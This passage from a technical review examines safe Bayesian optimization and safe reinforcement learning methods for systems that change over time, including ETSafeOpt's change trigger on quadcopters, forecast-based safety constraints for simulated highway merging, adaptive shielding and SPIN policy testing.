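The inertia test shows how the violations arise. With the heavier load, aggressive settings caused no dangerous vibration, so the learner accepted them as safe. When the load returned to normal, those settings were no longer safe, but without the task parameter the learner could not tell the two situations apart.

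Learning also got faster as the data grew. On the real drive, the search did not settle within the first 50 trials, but it settled in only 16 for the last value of the controller constant. After the elastic bands went on, the position error came close to its normal level within ten trials, and the controller readapted almost immediately when they came off.

In the test with steadily rising damping, time was the task parameter, as in TVSafeOpt. König and colleagues used Bogunovic and colleagues' gradual forgetting method, with a drift rate so low that readings 300 trials apart still had a correlation of 0.985. This slow forgetting was enough to prevent violations in all ten runs, but learning was slower than in the inertia test. On average, the learner's best setting met the criterion for stopping the search in only 74 of the 300 trials.

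To start, the method needs at least one setting known to be safe under every condition that may arise, whereas TVSafeOpt's initial settings need to be safe only at the first step. König and colleagues met this requirement with one cautious setting that worked throughout. They also note that a constant multiplier of 3 standard deviations is enough in practice. That may be true of their drive, but the theorem's guarantee doesn't cover this rule of thumb.

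A task parameter protects only against changes that affect it. If the speed noise changes with inertia but not with bearing wear, the learner will treat a drive with a worn bearing as unchanged. The speed noise also depends on the controller constants, which the learner itself chooses, so König and colleagues treated measured values within 0.15 of each other as the same condition.

For the compressors, this approach looks better than widening every range over time. In the simulation, the safety constraints depend only on the flows, the head and the demand, and wear affects only the power. With head and demand as inputs, the constraints would not change over time. The learner would need to account for elapsed time only when predicting power, where an error wastes energy but doesn't endanger a machine.

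### Later methods

*Efficient safe learning for controller tuning with experimental validation* (2023), a follow-up by König's group, applies the time-varying model and the safe search to continuous tuning of high-precision motion systems.

Hamoud, Usmanova and Levy (2025), in *Safety in the Face of Adversity*, prove that a learner can avoid violations entirely if the constraint changes by at most δ per round. They write the constraint as g(x) ≤ 0, where x is the learner's choice. The simplest version of their method considers only the choices for which g(x) was at most −δ in the previous round, and picks the one that would have earned the most reward in that round. Since g(x) can rise by at most δ between rounds, it is still at most 0 when the learner acts.

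The margin never accumulates because the learner sees the whole constraint function after every round, including its values for choices it didn't make. TVSafeOpt learns mainly about the setting it tries, so its margins for other settings keep growing. Hamoud and colleagues also assume that the problem is convex, so any mixture of two safe choices is safe, and that every round has a choice that clears the limit by a fixed amount. For suitably smooth problems, regret over T rounds is of order √((Vf + Vg)T), where Vf and Vg are the variation budgets for the reward and the constraint. If the constraint keeps changing by δ = 0.01 per round, the bound on average regret per round is about 0.1, ignoring constants, however long the run lasts.

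Change can also come from other learners. Tokmak, Schön and Baumann (2025), in *Towards safe control parameter tuning in distributed multi-agent systems*, consider groups of machines that tune themselves at the same time. Each machine communicates only with its neighbors, so its environment seems to change as the others learn. The timing of these changes is partly predictable because the machines start cautiously, explore more widely in the middle of the run, and settle down toward the end. The time kernel therefore allows for abrupt changes around the midpoint and smooth ones at either end, which requires knowing the length of the run in advance.

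Tokmak and colleagues drop the separate slope limit and derive the continuity they need from the norm bound B, which they assume is known. They demonstrate the method only in simulations, including one of a vehicle platoon.

*Lipschitz Safe Bayesian Optimization for Automotive Control* (2025) does the reverse. It keeps the slope limit, drops B, and aims for safety with certainty instead of high probability. Its constraints do not change over time, but if the noise never exceeds a known size, the same reasoning extends naturally to change. A setting is certainly safe if some past reading satisfies

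reading − largest possible noise − Lx · distance − L · age ≥ 0

Suppose a reading was 1, the noise is at most 0.1, and Lx is 1. A setting 0.3 away then has 0.6 to spare, which lasts six steps at L = 0.1. An engineer can compare each of these numbers with the machine's records, which is hardly possible with B. However, the records show only how fast the machine has changed in the past. If a valve fails and the safety value drops by 2 in one step, the rule will keep allowing the setting until a new reading shows the drop. Even then, older readings may keep the setting allowed for several more steps unless the learner discards them.

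## Quadcopters: detecting a change and returning to a backup controller

A valve that fails or a drone that picks up a load can change a system faster than any rate limit the designer chose. Event-Triggered SafeOpt (ETSafeOpt) sets no such limit, but treats the system as fixed and compares each new result with the model's prediction. If the two differ too much, it deletes its data, returns to a backup controller and explores again. Holzapfel and colleagues tested it on small quadcopters and recorded no crashes, while quadcopters using SafeOpt crashed after some of the same changes. However, their safety argument relies on the assumption that every relevant change produces a large difference between result and prediction, which is hard to ensure.

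### How ETSafeOpt works

The learner tunes four gains in the drone's position controller. Horizontal and vertical movement each have one gain for the response to the current error and one for the response to the accumulated error. Each gain can be between 0 and 10, and many settings in that range make the drone unstable. The backup controller uses the gains specified in the drone's firmware.

Each round is one flight past a series of waypoints. The learner scores the flight by taking a root of the drone's closest distance to each waypoint, adding the roots and negating the total. This score is both the reward and the safety measurement.

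1. The learner flies the backup controller and sets a minimum acceptable score a little below the result.
2. For a fixed number of rounds, it explores with the later variant of SafeOpt, which counts a setting as safe when its own lower bound is above the minimum.
3. It then stops exploring and keeps flying the setting with the best predicted score in the safe set.
4. After every flight, whether exploring or not, it compares the score with the prediction. If the difference exceeds a threshold, it flies the backup, calculates a new minimum and goes back to step 2. It keeps only the backup's new score and the score that caused the surprise.

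Holzapfel and colleagues scale the scores so that the backup gets −1 or somewhat better, which puts the minimum at about −1.23. An untested setting starts with a guess of −1 and a standard deviation of 1/3. Its lower bound, two standard deviations down, is −1.67, which is below the minimum, so the learner excludes it until flights at nearby settings provide evidence. Because the minimum is relative to the backup, a change that makes the backup fly worse also makes the learner accept worse flights from other settings.

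### The trigger

ETSafeOpt takes its trigger from Brunzema, von Rohr and colleagues (2022), in *Event-Triggered Time-Varying Bayesian Optimization*, who designed it for a learner without safety constraints. In the version for quadcopters, the learner resets if

|score − prediction| > m(t) · (¾s + ¼σ), where m(t) = √(2 ln(π²t²/3δ))

Here t is the number of rounds since the last reset, s is the model's standard deviation for the setting just flown, σ is the noise and δ is the error allowance. A difference in either direction counts, so an unexpectedly good flight also causes a reset.

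With an error allowance of 10 percent, s = 0.05 and σ = 0.016 (the noise on the real drone), the bracket is 0.0375 + 0.004 = 0.0415. The threshold rises from about 0.11 in the first round, when m is 2.64, to about 0.19 by the thirtieth, when m is 4.54. The last column of the table shows how often the trigger would detect a drop of 0.15 on a single flight, if both the prediction error and the noise follow a bell curve.

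| Rounds since reset | m(t) | Threshold | Chance of detecting a drop of 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.64 | 0.11 | 78% |
| 10 | 4.02 | 0.17 | 37% |
| 30 | 4.54 | 0.19 | 23% |
| 1,000 | 5.88 | 0.24 | 4% |

The threshold grows because the 10 percent error allowance has to cover the whole run. If every round had a 6 percent chance of a false alarm, one would come about every 16 rounds, and a learner that ran long enough would be certain to reset for no reason. The formula therefore gives later rounds smaller shares of the allowance, from 6.1 percentage points in the first round to 0.007 in the thirtieth, so the total never exceeds 10 percent, however long the run lasts.

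All of this limits false alarms. The underlying theorem bounds how often an unchanging function should produce a large surprise. It puts no limit on how often the trigger misses a real change, and every reduction in false alarms makes misses more likely.

Brunzema and colleagues' original formula has no fractions in the bracket, which gives thresholds of 0.17 and 0.30 for the same two rounds. In round 30 it would detect a drop of 0.15 only about once in 500 flights. Holzapfel and colleagues added the fractions because the growing threshold could hide later changes, but the theorem then no longer supports the 10 percent allowance. If the learner has flown one setting ten times by round 20 and s has fallen to about 0.005, the threshold is 0.034, or about two standard deviations of the expected difference. Roughly 4 percent of flights would then cause a false alarm, compared with the 0.015 percent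 allowed for that round under the theorem.

The same calculation shows that the learner is much more sensitive to a change when it repeats a familiar setting than when it explores. At a familiar setting, it will almost certainly detect a drop of 0.15. During exploration, SafeOpt picks settings with wide ranges, so s is large and the same drop can fall within ordinary uncertainty. Exploration is also when the learner relies most on the edges of its safe set.

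### What the safety claim assumes

In their proof, Holzapfel and colleagues divide the run into stretches without change, and SafeOpt's guarantee applies within each one. They need four more assumptions to show that the system moves safely from one stretch to the next.

The backup controller must keep the system stable in every condition that may arise, and settings close to it must also be safe. This is reasonable for the kinds of change an engineer expects, since manufacturers often supply a setting that is robust but performs only moderately well. Covering unforeseen changes would mean guaranteeing that the backup works in conditions nobody has described. For example, no choice of position gains will stabilize a quadcopter that has lost a propeller. TVSafeOpt, by contrast, needs safe settings only at the start.

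Changes must also be separated by a minimum time, which control engineers call the dwell time. In the simulations, exploration took 15 rounds. If conditions changed every ten rounds, the learner would never finish exploring and would spend the whole run in the phase when its trigger is least sensitive. Unpredictable changes may not be spaced far enough apart. When a part fails, for example, the extra load often makes another failure more likely.

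The method assumes that the setting in use when the change happens will not cause a crash under the new conditions. No version of the trigger can protect the flight in which the change happens, because the learner must complete that flight before comparing its score with the prediction. Tuning may increase the risk, because a setting closely matched to the old conditions can have little margin in the new ones, as the aggressive settings did in König and colleagues' inertia test. For systems that cannot meet this assumption, Holzapfel and colleagues suggest adding crash prevention from GoSafe, a family of methods that can switch to a backup during a trial.

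Finally, the learner must detect every change that matters, but the proof assumes much of what a user would want it to show about detection. The trigger checks only the setting the drone has just flown. Suppose a change lowers the score of that setting from −0.80 to −0.85 and the score of another setting in the safe set from −1.00 to −1.50. During exploration, a surprise of 0.05 is too small to cause a reset. The second setting therefore stays in the safe set, and SafeOpt may choose it for the next flight, even though its score is now far below the minimum of −1.23. A danger that has no effect on tracking, such as an overheating motor, would not set off the trigger.

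The guarantee within each stretch also has a gap. ETSafeOpt uses confidence bounds of two standard deviations, which Holzapfel and colleagues chose because they let the drone learn faster and its battery is small. In *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025) write that with such rules of thumb "all theoretical safety guarantees are lost". Their numerical experiments found significant violations of the bounds even in fairly easy problems. Trimpe also worked on ETSafeOpt, so this is partly a correction from the same research group. Proven bounds exist, but like TVSafeOpt's, they require knowing the norm of the unknown function.

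### The flights

Holzapfel and colleagues compared ETSafeOpt with the backup controller and with two versions of SafeOpt, one that explored throughout the run and one that explored for the same limited number of rounds as ETSafeOpt, then kept its best setting. In every test, the change came after the limited exploration ended. Simulated runs lasted 60 rounds, with 15 for exploration. Runs on the real drone, a Crazyflie 2.1, lasted 16 or 20 rounds, with seven or nine for exploration.

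The most dangerous change affected the attitude controller, which tilts the drone and operates at a level below the position controller that the learner tunes. Holzapfel and colleagues cut the attitude controller's gains to 65 percent of their original values in simulation and to 40 percent on the real drone. The drone then behaves as if it were harder to rotate than the controller was designed for, by a factor of about 1.5 in simulation and 2.5 on the real drone.

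| Crashes after the attitude controller changed | Simulation | Real drone |
|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt, unlimited exploration | 50 of 50 runs | 2 of 10 runs |
| SafeOpt, limited exploration | none | 2 of 10 runs |
| ETSafeOpt | none | none |

In the simulation, the version that stopped exploring kept a setting that still worked after the change, and it never crashed. The version that kept exploring used data from old flights to decide which gains were safe, and in every run it eventually tried unsafe ones. ETSafeOpt also explored again, but it started from the backup controller and did not use the old data.

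The results on the real drone are much weaker evidence. Even if ETSafeOpt crashed in 20 percent of runs, it would have about an 11 percent chance of completing ten runs without a crash. The limited version's two crashes also need explaining, because it follows the same procedure as ETSafeOpt until the change. If either crash came on the first flight after the change, ETSafeOpt faced the same risk and avoided it by luck. If both came later, returning to the backup probably helped. Holzapfel and colleagues note that each flight affected the next despite a pause between them, so the same setting could work on one flight and cause a crash on another.

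Two other tests changed the flight path. In one, the drone switched from a flat figure eight to a flat hourglass shape. The controller gains that suited the first path also suited the second, so the scores hardly changed and ETSafeOpt did not reset. It performed about as well as limited SafeOpt and better than the backup. A method that reset at every change of task would have returned to the backup and used up to 15 flights to find suitable gains again. On the real drone, SafeOpt with unlimited exploration did slightly better toward the end of this test because the limited exploration had been too short to find the best gains.

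In the other test, the new figure eight included climbs and descents. The scores changed sharply, and ETSafeOpt reset. In simulation, it then outperformed both versions of SafeOpt. On the real drone, it outperformed limited SafeOpt but found its best setting only on the last flight, so it spent most of the flights after the change recovering.

These tests cover sudden changes that occur while the learner is repeating a setting it knows well, which is when the trigger is most sensitive. None of them covers gradual changes or changes during exploration.

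### Resetting on a surprise or on a schedule

Brunzema and colleagues report much more data on the trigger itself, though only for reward. Their 2025 journal version compares the trigger with scheduled resets and gradual forgetting on 50 randomly generated functions that drift at a rate ε, as in Bogunovic and colleagues' model. The table gives the median reward lost per step over 400 steps.

| Method | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.03 | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.05, learner assumes 0.001 | ε = 0.05, learner assumes 0.2 |
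|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps all data | 0.75 | 1.05 | 1.28 | 1.28 | 1.28 |
| Scheduled resets | 0.62 | 0.83 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 1.05 |
| Resets on a surprise | 0.48 | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Gradual forgetting | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.96 | 1.22 |

Gradual forgetting is clearly best when its assumed drift rate is accurate. If that rate is much too high or much too low, the trigger does better because it doesn't use a rate. The trigger also did best on the office temperature data, where its resets tended to coincide with the changes between day and night. It did best again on a simulated cart balancing a pole, after the friction in the bearing suddenly rose to 2.5 times its original level.

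Part of this advantage comes from resetting about as often as the problem requires. When Brunzema and colleagues set the scheduled method to reset at the trigger's average interval, its results improved for slow drift. For faster drift, the timing of each reset mattered more. At ε = 0.01, raising the error allowance from 0.5 percent to 50 percent increased the average number of resets from 2.7 to 4.0 but hardly affected regret. Extra resets would be worse for a safe learner, since each one brings another round of exploration.

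The journal version also adds a theorem that covers any rule that resets at intervals within a set range, even one that picks the worst moments. The theorem's bound loosens as the range widens, but the trigger performed better when it had more freedom over when to reset. So the theorem doesn't explain why the trigger works, and it doesn't cover safety.

### Missed changes and false alarms

Li and colleagues, who designed TVSafeOpt, object that the trigger "may not trigger reliably during changes, posing a safety risk". They cite ETSafeOpt's miss at step 170 of the moving-disk test and describe the trigger as naturally insensitive to continuous change.

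Suppose all scores fall by 0.01 per flight, and the model bases its prediction for the next setting on nearby flights that are about five rounds old. The surprise is then about 0.05, far below the threshold of 0.17 in round ten. Each new reading also lowers the predictions a little, which keeps later surprises small. A setting that scored −1.10 on the first flight would score −1.24 on the fifteenth, which is below the minimum, but the model may still classify it as safe if no recent flight tested a similar setting.

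Noise can also hide sudden changes. Brunzema and colleagues ran a test with two abrupt changes in which the noise was as large as the typical variation in the function. The trigger reliably caught the first change but the second only about half the time. With a tenth of the noise variance, it had by far the lowest regret of the methods they compared.

MASTER, an algorithm for changing environments, is an extreme case. It doesn't need to know in advance how much the environment will change, and in theory it has the best possible regret. But *Is Prior-Free Black-Box Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning Feasible?* (2024) shows that MASTER's change detector is ineffective in runs of up to at least 1.24 billion steps, so over any realistic run the algorithm performs about as well as one that restarts at random.

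A trigger can also reset the learner before anything has changed if the model fits the system badly. Brunzema and colleagues' trigger did this on two standard test functions that differ from what the Gaussian process assumes. The resets did little harm with two inputs, but with six, relearning caused such a setback that a learner that never deleted data did better. ETSafeOpt was left out of the gas compressor test because it reset too often, though the changes in that test were real.

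Li and colleagues' test is a poor fit for ETSafeOpt, which Holzapfel and colleagues designed for systems that stay in one condition for a while and then switch. The moving disk in the test never stays still for long. Even so, ETSafeOpt's safe set contained far fewer unsafe settings than SafeOpt's. TVSafeOpt did better still, but a sudden failure can exceed its assumed rate of change, while ETSafeOpt's trigger can miss a slow drift. Li and colleagues also used an error allowance of 1 percent, stricter than Brunzema and colleagues' 10 percent, but this raises the threshold by only about a tenth at round 30.

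The reply justifies choosing this method for systems that switch abruptly, but it doesn't support the safety claim, because a user who doesn't know what will change can't confirm in advance that the change will be sudden, large and visible at the setting in use. Li and colleagues list ETSafeOpt as having no safety guarantee, while Holzapfel and colleagues state one as a corollary. Both descriptions are defensible, and the choice between them depends on whether it is acceptable to assume that every relevant change is detected. That seems too much to assume for a safety-critical machine. Holzapfel and colleagues call the method a first step.

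*A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* recommends building the rate of change into the model when engineers know it, and calls triggers promising when they don't. It adds that a trigger depends more on knowing how the score varies between settings, because an error in that knowledge looks the same as a change over time. Engineers could also combine the two approaches, using a widening margin for slow drift and a trigger for jumps that exceed the assumed rate.

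### Making the trigger more reliable

Brunzema and colleagues suggest capping the noise term after a certain number of rounds so that the threshold stops growing. The cap removes the limit on false alarms over an endless run, but this is worth accepting if a missed change can destroy the quadcopter and a false alarm uses up 15 flights.

They also warn against letting the model continually re-estimate its noise level. After a change, old and new readings disagree, and the model can fit the disagreement as noise. This raises the trigger's threshold just when the trigger should detect the change. They propose estimating the noise and smoothness from the first few readings after each reset, then holding both fixed while the trigger checks for changes. The quadcopter experiments avoided the problem by setting the noise from earlier measurements and the smoothness from simulation.

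A trigger could also combine evidence from several flights, which Brunzema and colleagues leave to future work. Suppose the learner has flown a setting ten times, then makes ten more flights with it that each fall about 0.02 short of the original prediction. None of these shortfalls reaches the threshold of 0.034, but their average is nearly three standard errors from zero, even after allowing for the uncertainty in the prediction. The learner must keep the original prediction fixed during the comparison, or the new readings would gradually pull it down.

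The last change is to keep some recent readings when the trigger fires, instead of deleting nearly everything. The learner can work backward from the latest reading and keep those that are consistent with each other, up to twice the number of inputs. In tests with eight inputs, this brought the trigger's performance close to that of gradual forgetting with the correct drift rate. If the drift is smooth, the trigger fires repeatedly, and the stored readings act as a window whose length adjusts automatically. A safe learner would need a stricter check, because readings from widely separated settings rarely contradict each other. An old flight that made a distant setting look safe could pass the test and immediately return that setting to the safe set.

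## Merging traffic: forecasting whether the learner can adapt in time

ETSafeOpt detects a change when a flight doesn't match its prediction, so the drone has to get through that flight safely before it can adapt. A car in traffic may crash first, as in Tomashevskiy's survey, which gives the example of a self-driving car whose control system adjusts too slowly to an unfamiliar environment. *Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (Tomashevskiy, July 2026) makes adjustment speed a safety criterion. The learner forecasts how much traffic conditions will change and compares the forecast with the changes it has recovered from before. If the forecast change is larger, the learner drives more cautiously before the change arrives.

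### From recent driving to a risk limit

The method repeats these steps at every decision:

1. A neural network reads a window of recent transitions, each made up of a state, an action and the next state. It condenses them into a short list of numbers that describes the current traffic conditions.
2. A second network forecasts these numbers ten steps ahead.
3. The learner calculates the distance A between the forecast and the current numbers.
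4. It divides A by its recovery capacity C. To set C, Tomashevskiy collects the shifts in training after which the violation rate stayed below a tolerated level for 1,000 steps, and takes a high quantile of their sizes.
5. If the ratio ρ = A/C is above 1, the learner lowers its risk limit from τ₀ to τ₀ − λ(ρ − 1), where λ sets how strongly it reacts.
6. A filter, known as a shield, estimates the risk of the action the learner wants to take, using the gaps to other cars and the time to a possible collision. If the risk is over the limit, the shield substitutes the action with the lowest risk.

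The study doesn't give values for C, τ₀ or λ, so the following numbers are invented. Let C = 2, τ₀ = 0.30 and λ = 0.2, and suppose the learner's policy selects keeping its current speed, which has a risk of 0.25.

| Forecast shift A | Ratio ρ | Risk limit | Keeping speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.30 | allowed |
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.30 | allowed |
| 3 | 1.5 | 0.20 | replaced |
| 5 | 2.5 | 0.00 | replaced |

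If changing lanes has a risk of 0.15 and slowing down has a risk of 0.05, the shield slows the car in both of the last two rows. In the third row, it does so even though changing lanes is within the limit. In the fourth row, no action is within the limit, and the shield again falls back on the one with the lowest risk. The limit therefore affects how often the shield steps in, but not which action it takes.

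The learner can also use the ratio during training. When ρ is above 1, it subtracts β(ρ − 1) times the action's risk from the reward, where β scales the penalty.

The ratio uses a distance, which has no direction, so a forecast that dense traffic will thin out can raise it as much as a forecast of the reverse. C also includes only the shifts the learner recovered from. Suppose the learner recovered from shifts of size 1, 2, 2 and 6 but not from shifts of 3 and 4. The 90th percentile of the successes is about 5, so the learner would treat a forecast shift of 4 as manageable.

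### The merging experiment

Tomashevskiy tested the method in merge-v0, a small driving simulation. In the standard version, described in the Farama Foundation's *Merge*, the learner's car is already on the highway and must keep up its speed while making room for cars that join from a ramp. The learner makes one decision per second. In the Farama Foundation's source code, the car starts 340 meters from the finish, so at 20 to 30 meters per second a drive takes 12 to 17 decisions unless the car crashes.

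In the experiment, traffic conditions vary in density, the speed and aggressiveness of other drivers, and sensor noise. At each step, the conditions switch with probability one half. The learner is a DQN, a standard method in which a neural network estimates the future reward of each action. Tomashevskiy trained four variants for 20,000 steps each, with ten random seeds. A violation can be a collision, too small a gap, or too short a time to collision. The table shows the percentage of steps with a violation, with 95 percent confidence intervals.

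| Variant | First 1,000 steps after a switch | 3,000 to 5,000 steps after a switch | Worst 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety mechanism | 6.90 ± 0.69 | 6.98 ± 0.54 | 8.40 ± 0.39 |
| Reward penalty only | 5.60 ± 2.18 | 5.98 ± 0.54 | 4.15 ± 2.67 |
| Shield only | 5.10 ± 1.18 | 3.08 ± 0.64 | 3.35 ± 1.67 |
| Penalty and shield | 4.40 ± 1.03 | 4.02 ± 0.31 | 5.35 ± 0.98 |

The combination had 36 percent fewer violations than the unprotected learner in the first 1,000 steps after a switch. Its lead over the shield alone in that period was well within the margin of error, and the shield alone did better in the later period.

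The first column is a poor measure of recovery from a switch. Conditions change every two steps on average, so each stretch of 1,000 steps contains about 500 further switches, and the stretches together cover almost the whole run. The column is therefore close to an overall violation rate, which the study doesn't report separately. The unprotected learner's rates in the first two columns are nearly identical, which fits this reading. Tomashevskiy acknowledges that the stretches can include more switches, and also ran tests with less frequent switching. In those tests, the combination again had fewer violations than the unprotected learner, but even at the lowest switching rate, 1 percent per step, a stretch contains about ten switches.

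The same problem affects C if Tomashevskiy calibrated it at the main experiment's switching rate. Whatever the size of the shift that started it, every 1,000-step recovery period would then contain a similar mixture of conditions and have a similar violation rate, so either nearly all shifts would count as recoverable or nearly none would.

The last column can't be entirely right. It gives the highest rate in any stretch of 1,000 steps, and the first column averages over some of those stretches, so the first can't exceed the last. Yet the first is higher for the penalty alone and the shield alone. The study also leaves out task reward, so the safer variants may have driven more slowly.

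Most importantly, the experiment doesn't include a shield with a fixed risk limit for comparison. Tomashevskiy's shield blocks actions whose risk is above τ₀ even when the ratio is below 1, so the results don't show how much of the improvement comes from the forecast.

### What a learner can forecast when conditions switch at random

If there are only two sets of conditions and the switching probability is one half, the past doesn't help to predict which set comes next. With more than two, knowing the current conditions helps a little, but not for long. Suppose there are four, the switching probability is still one half, and each switch is equally likely to lead to any of the other three. The current conditions then have a 50 percent chance of being in force at the next step, 27.8 percent three steps ahead, and 25.001 percent ten steps ahead, compared with 25 percent for a blind guess.

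For a network trained to minimize squared error, the best ten-step forecast is then the average of all conditions, whatever the traffic is like now. A becomes the distance between the present conditions and that average, so the ratio measures how unusual the current traffic is instead of how fast it is about to change. With two equally common conditions, at −1 and 1 on some scale, the forecast is always 0 and A is always 1, so the method reduces to a shield with a fixed risk limit.

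The actual networks may differ from this ideal. For example, if the window of transitions is longer than ten steps, the present window overlaps with the one the network has to forecast. The network can then predict only the part of the answer that describes traffic the car has already passed.

Rarer switches make the forecast more accurate but not more useful. At a switch probability of 1 percent per step, the current conditions have a 91 percent chance of holding ten steps later, so the best forecast is close to "no change". That forecast is the same just before a switch as at any other time. The time since the last switch doesn't help predict the next one either, because the probability of a switch is the same at every step.

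The shield probably reduced violations because it checks gaps and closing speeds, which indicate danger in any traffic. If so, the result is useful, but it isn't evidence for using adaptation speed as a safety criterion.

Forecasts can work well when conditions follow a pattern. Xie, Harrison and Finn (2020), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning amidst Lifelong Non-Stationarity*, introduced LILAC, a learner that infers hidden conditions from past episodes and forecasts them for the next one. In one test, a simulated robot arm reached for an invisible target that moved around a circle by a fixed angle after each episode. LILAC did about equally well at all four speeds tested, from 0.2 to 0.8 radians per episode. LILAC has no safety constraints, and Xie and colleagues assume that conditions in one episode depend on earlier ones, much as a clear sky is unlikely to turn to rain a moment later.

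### LILAC+ and its three kinds of constraint

*Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning under Nonstationarity via Adaptive Safety Constraints* (Tomashevskiy, May 2026) adds such constraints in a system called LILAC+. The car may carry out an action only if it satisfies all three kinds.

Context-based constraints set the required gaps, time to collision and permitted closing speed according to current and forecast traffic. In denser traffic, for example, the car might have to keep a longer gap.

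Adaptation-speed constraints tighten those requirements when the forecast change is too fast for the learner. They use a ratio much like the one in the July study. Here the learner's capacity is the largest recent change after which the car returned to permitted actions without using its fallback. If no such change is on record, the system uses a cautious default.

Soft-to-hard constraints turn a total allowance for harm into a limit on each step. If B is the remaining allowance and N the number of steps left, the limit is

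(B/N) / (1 + αR + β·max(0, ρ − 1))

where R is the forecast risk and α and β are weights. To take invented numbers again, an allowance of 6 over 300 steps gives 0.02 per step. If αR and β(ρ − 1) are both 0.5, the limit falls to 0.01. Whatever the car doesn't use stays in the allowance and raises later limits.

The main test used strong changes in traffic, with 30 runs from ten seeds.

| Method | Violations | Reward |
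|---|---|---|
| No constraints | 165.10 | 177.56 |
| Fixed constraints | 4.76 | 119.48 |
| LILAC+ | 1.55 | 109.70 |

Fixed constraints alone removed 97 percent of the violations. LILAC+ removed two thirds of the rest but earned 8 percent less reward than the fixed constraints. Somewhat stricter fixed constraints might have achieved the same, but the test didn't include them. The reported standard deviation for LILAC+, 0.01 violations, is also puzzling. If each run produced a whole number of violations, an average of 1.55 would require a standard deviation of at least 0.5, so the figures make sense only if each run's value is itself an average.

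Tomashevskiy tested LILAC+ both on changes like those in training and on changes it had not seen, and reports fewer violations than with either alternative. The results table covers only the strong-change test and doesn't separate the two kinds of change. Even the unseen changes were easier than they would be on a road, because LILAC+ read the current density, aggressiveness and noise directly from the simulator and never had to recognize unfamiliar traffic from its own observations. Its forecasts came from counts of past switches between traffic conditions, weighted toward no change, so they would have contained no information about a type of switch that had never happened before.

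### How much the forecast adds

A third study, *Proactive Context-Forecasted Safety Constraints for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (Tomashevskiy, September 2026), makes the comparison missing from the July experiment. Traffic conditions stay fixed during each drive and may change before the next. The table gives collision rates when the chance of a change was 30 percent, averaged over two learning methods, DQN and PPO.

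| Safety mechanism | Collision rate |
|---|---|
| None | 17.52% |
| Fixed constraint | 6.72% |
| Constraint based on current conditions | 2.74% |
| Constraint based on forecast conditions | 2.03% |
| Forecast with an allowance for its error | 0.21% |

The forecast by itself lowered the rate by only 0.7 percentage points, and allowing for its error lowered it by another 1.8. To allow for that error, the system measures how far its recent forecasts missed and draws a region around the new forecast that would have contained a chosen share of the actual conditions. An action then has to be safe under the worst conditions in that region, which the system approximates with a few samples.

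This looks more like general caution than foresight. In the study's formula, the system checks the car's position k steps ahead against the traffic it forecasts k drives ahead, although traffic doesn't change during a drive. The check still helps because an action that is safe across a wide range of traffic is more likely to be safe in the actual traffic. When nothing changed, the full method cut DQN's collision rate from 5.55 to 0.21 percent, so much of its benefit doesn't depend on predicting change. In the comparison above, the full method also earned more reward, 11.73 against 10.47 with no safety mechanism.

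### A shield that adjusts to its own errors

A shield can adapt to new conditions without forecasting them. In *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts*, Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues (2025) study simulated robots whose mass, friction and other physical properties change between episodes. They train a set of neural networks in advance, each representing one possible pattern of movement. While the robot is moving, the system finds the weighted sum of these patterns that best fits the robot's recent transitions. This takes only a small least-squares calculation and no retraining.

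The shield uses the result to predict where each candidate action would lead, then subtracts a margin that depends on recent prediction errors. Suppose an action should leave the robot 0.30 meters from a hazard. If recent errors have mostly been under 0.05 meters, the shield subtracts twice that amount and allows the action, since 0.20 meters remain. If the floor becomes slippery and errors grow to 0.20 meters, the same calculation gives −0.10 and the shield blocks the action. The margin widens only after some predictions have been wrong, so it is too small for the first few steps on the slippery floor.

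Kwon and colleagues tested with physical properties outside the training range and added obstacles. Combining the shield with a training penalty for risky actions gave a better balance of reward and safety than six other methods, even though those methods received the true physical properties as inputs. The full safety check ran on 7 to 29 percent of steps, and episodes took 5 to 45 percent longer to compute. Each method had only three training runs per task.

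Their theorem limits the long-run rate of violations to δ + ε(1 − δ), where δ is the rate at which prediction errors exceed the margin and ε reflects how often the shield can't select a safe action. With δ = 2 percent, the limit is 2 percent if a safe action is always available and about 7 percent if ε is 5 percent. The theorem doesn't guarantee that ε is small, and a car boxed in by other traffic may have no safe action left even if its shield predicts well.

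### Testing a new policy on its forecast performance

Forecasts can also help a system decide whether to change its policy. *Towards Safe Policy Improvement for Non-Stationary MDPs* (Chandak, Jordan and colleagues, 2020) presents SPIN, a method for cases such as insulin dosing, where a doctor's prescription already works and an update should not make things worse. Safety here means that a new policy will perform at least as well as the existing one in a future episode, with a probability the user chooses.

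SPIN uses one part of its data to find a promising candidate and the rest to test it:

1. For each past episode, it estimates how well the candidate would have done. If the candidate is twice as likely as the old policy to take the actions that led to a reward, that reward counts double.
2. It fits a smooth curve to these estimates over time and extends the curve to the future episode.
3. To measure the uncertainty, it takes the gaps between the estimates and the curve, flips the sign of each at random, and adds them back to the curve. It then fits a new curve and makes a new forecast. Many repetitions show how much the forecast could vary.
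4. It does the same for the existing policy, and switches only if the candidate's lower bound is above the existing policy's upper bound.

If the candidate's forecast is 12 with a lower bound of 10.5, and the existing policy's forecast is 9 with an upper bound of 10, SPIN switches to the candidate. If that upper bound were 11, SPIN would keep the existing policy. The first step can be very noisy because the ratios multiply along an episode. Ten actions that are each twice as likely under the candidate give a weight of 1,024.

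Chandak and colleagues tested SPIN on a simulated recommender system whose user's interests changed with the seasons. The table shows how often each method adopted a policy worse than the original. The target was at most 5 percent.

| Method | No change | Slow | Medium | Fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPIN | 0.0% | 4.7% | 6.4% | 6.6% |
| Safety test that assumes no change | 0.0% | 19.8% | 15.3% | 11.9% |
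| Forecast without a safety test | 9.4% | 37.6% | 40.2% | 38.6% |

The test that assumes no change did worst when change was slow. Fast change made the data so noisy that the test rarely had enough evidence to switch, but under slow change the data seemed to strongly support a wrong conclusion. SPIN came close to the target but exceeded it at the two higher speeds, and its guarantee holds only as the amount of data approaches infinity. When nothing changed, allowing for change reduced the improvement over the original policy, which was 0.62 for SPIN and 0.85 for the simpler test.

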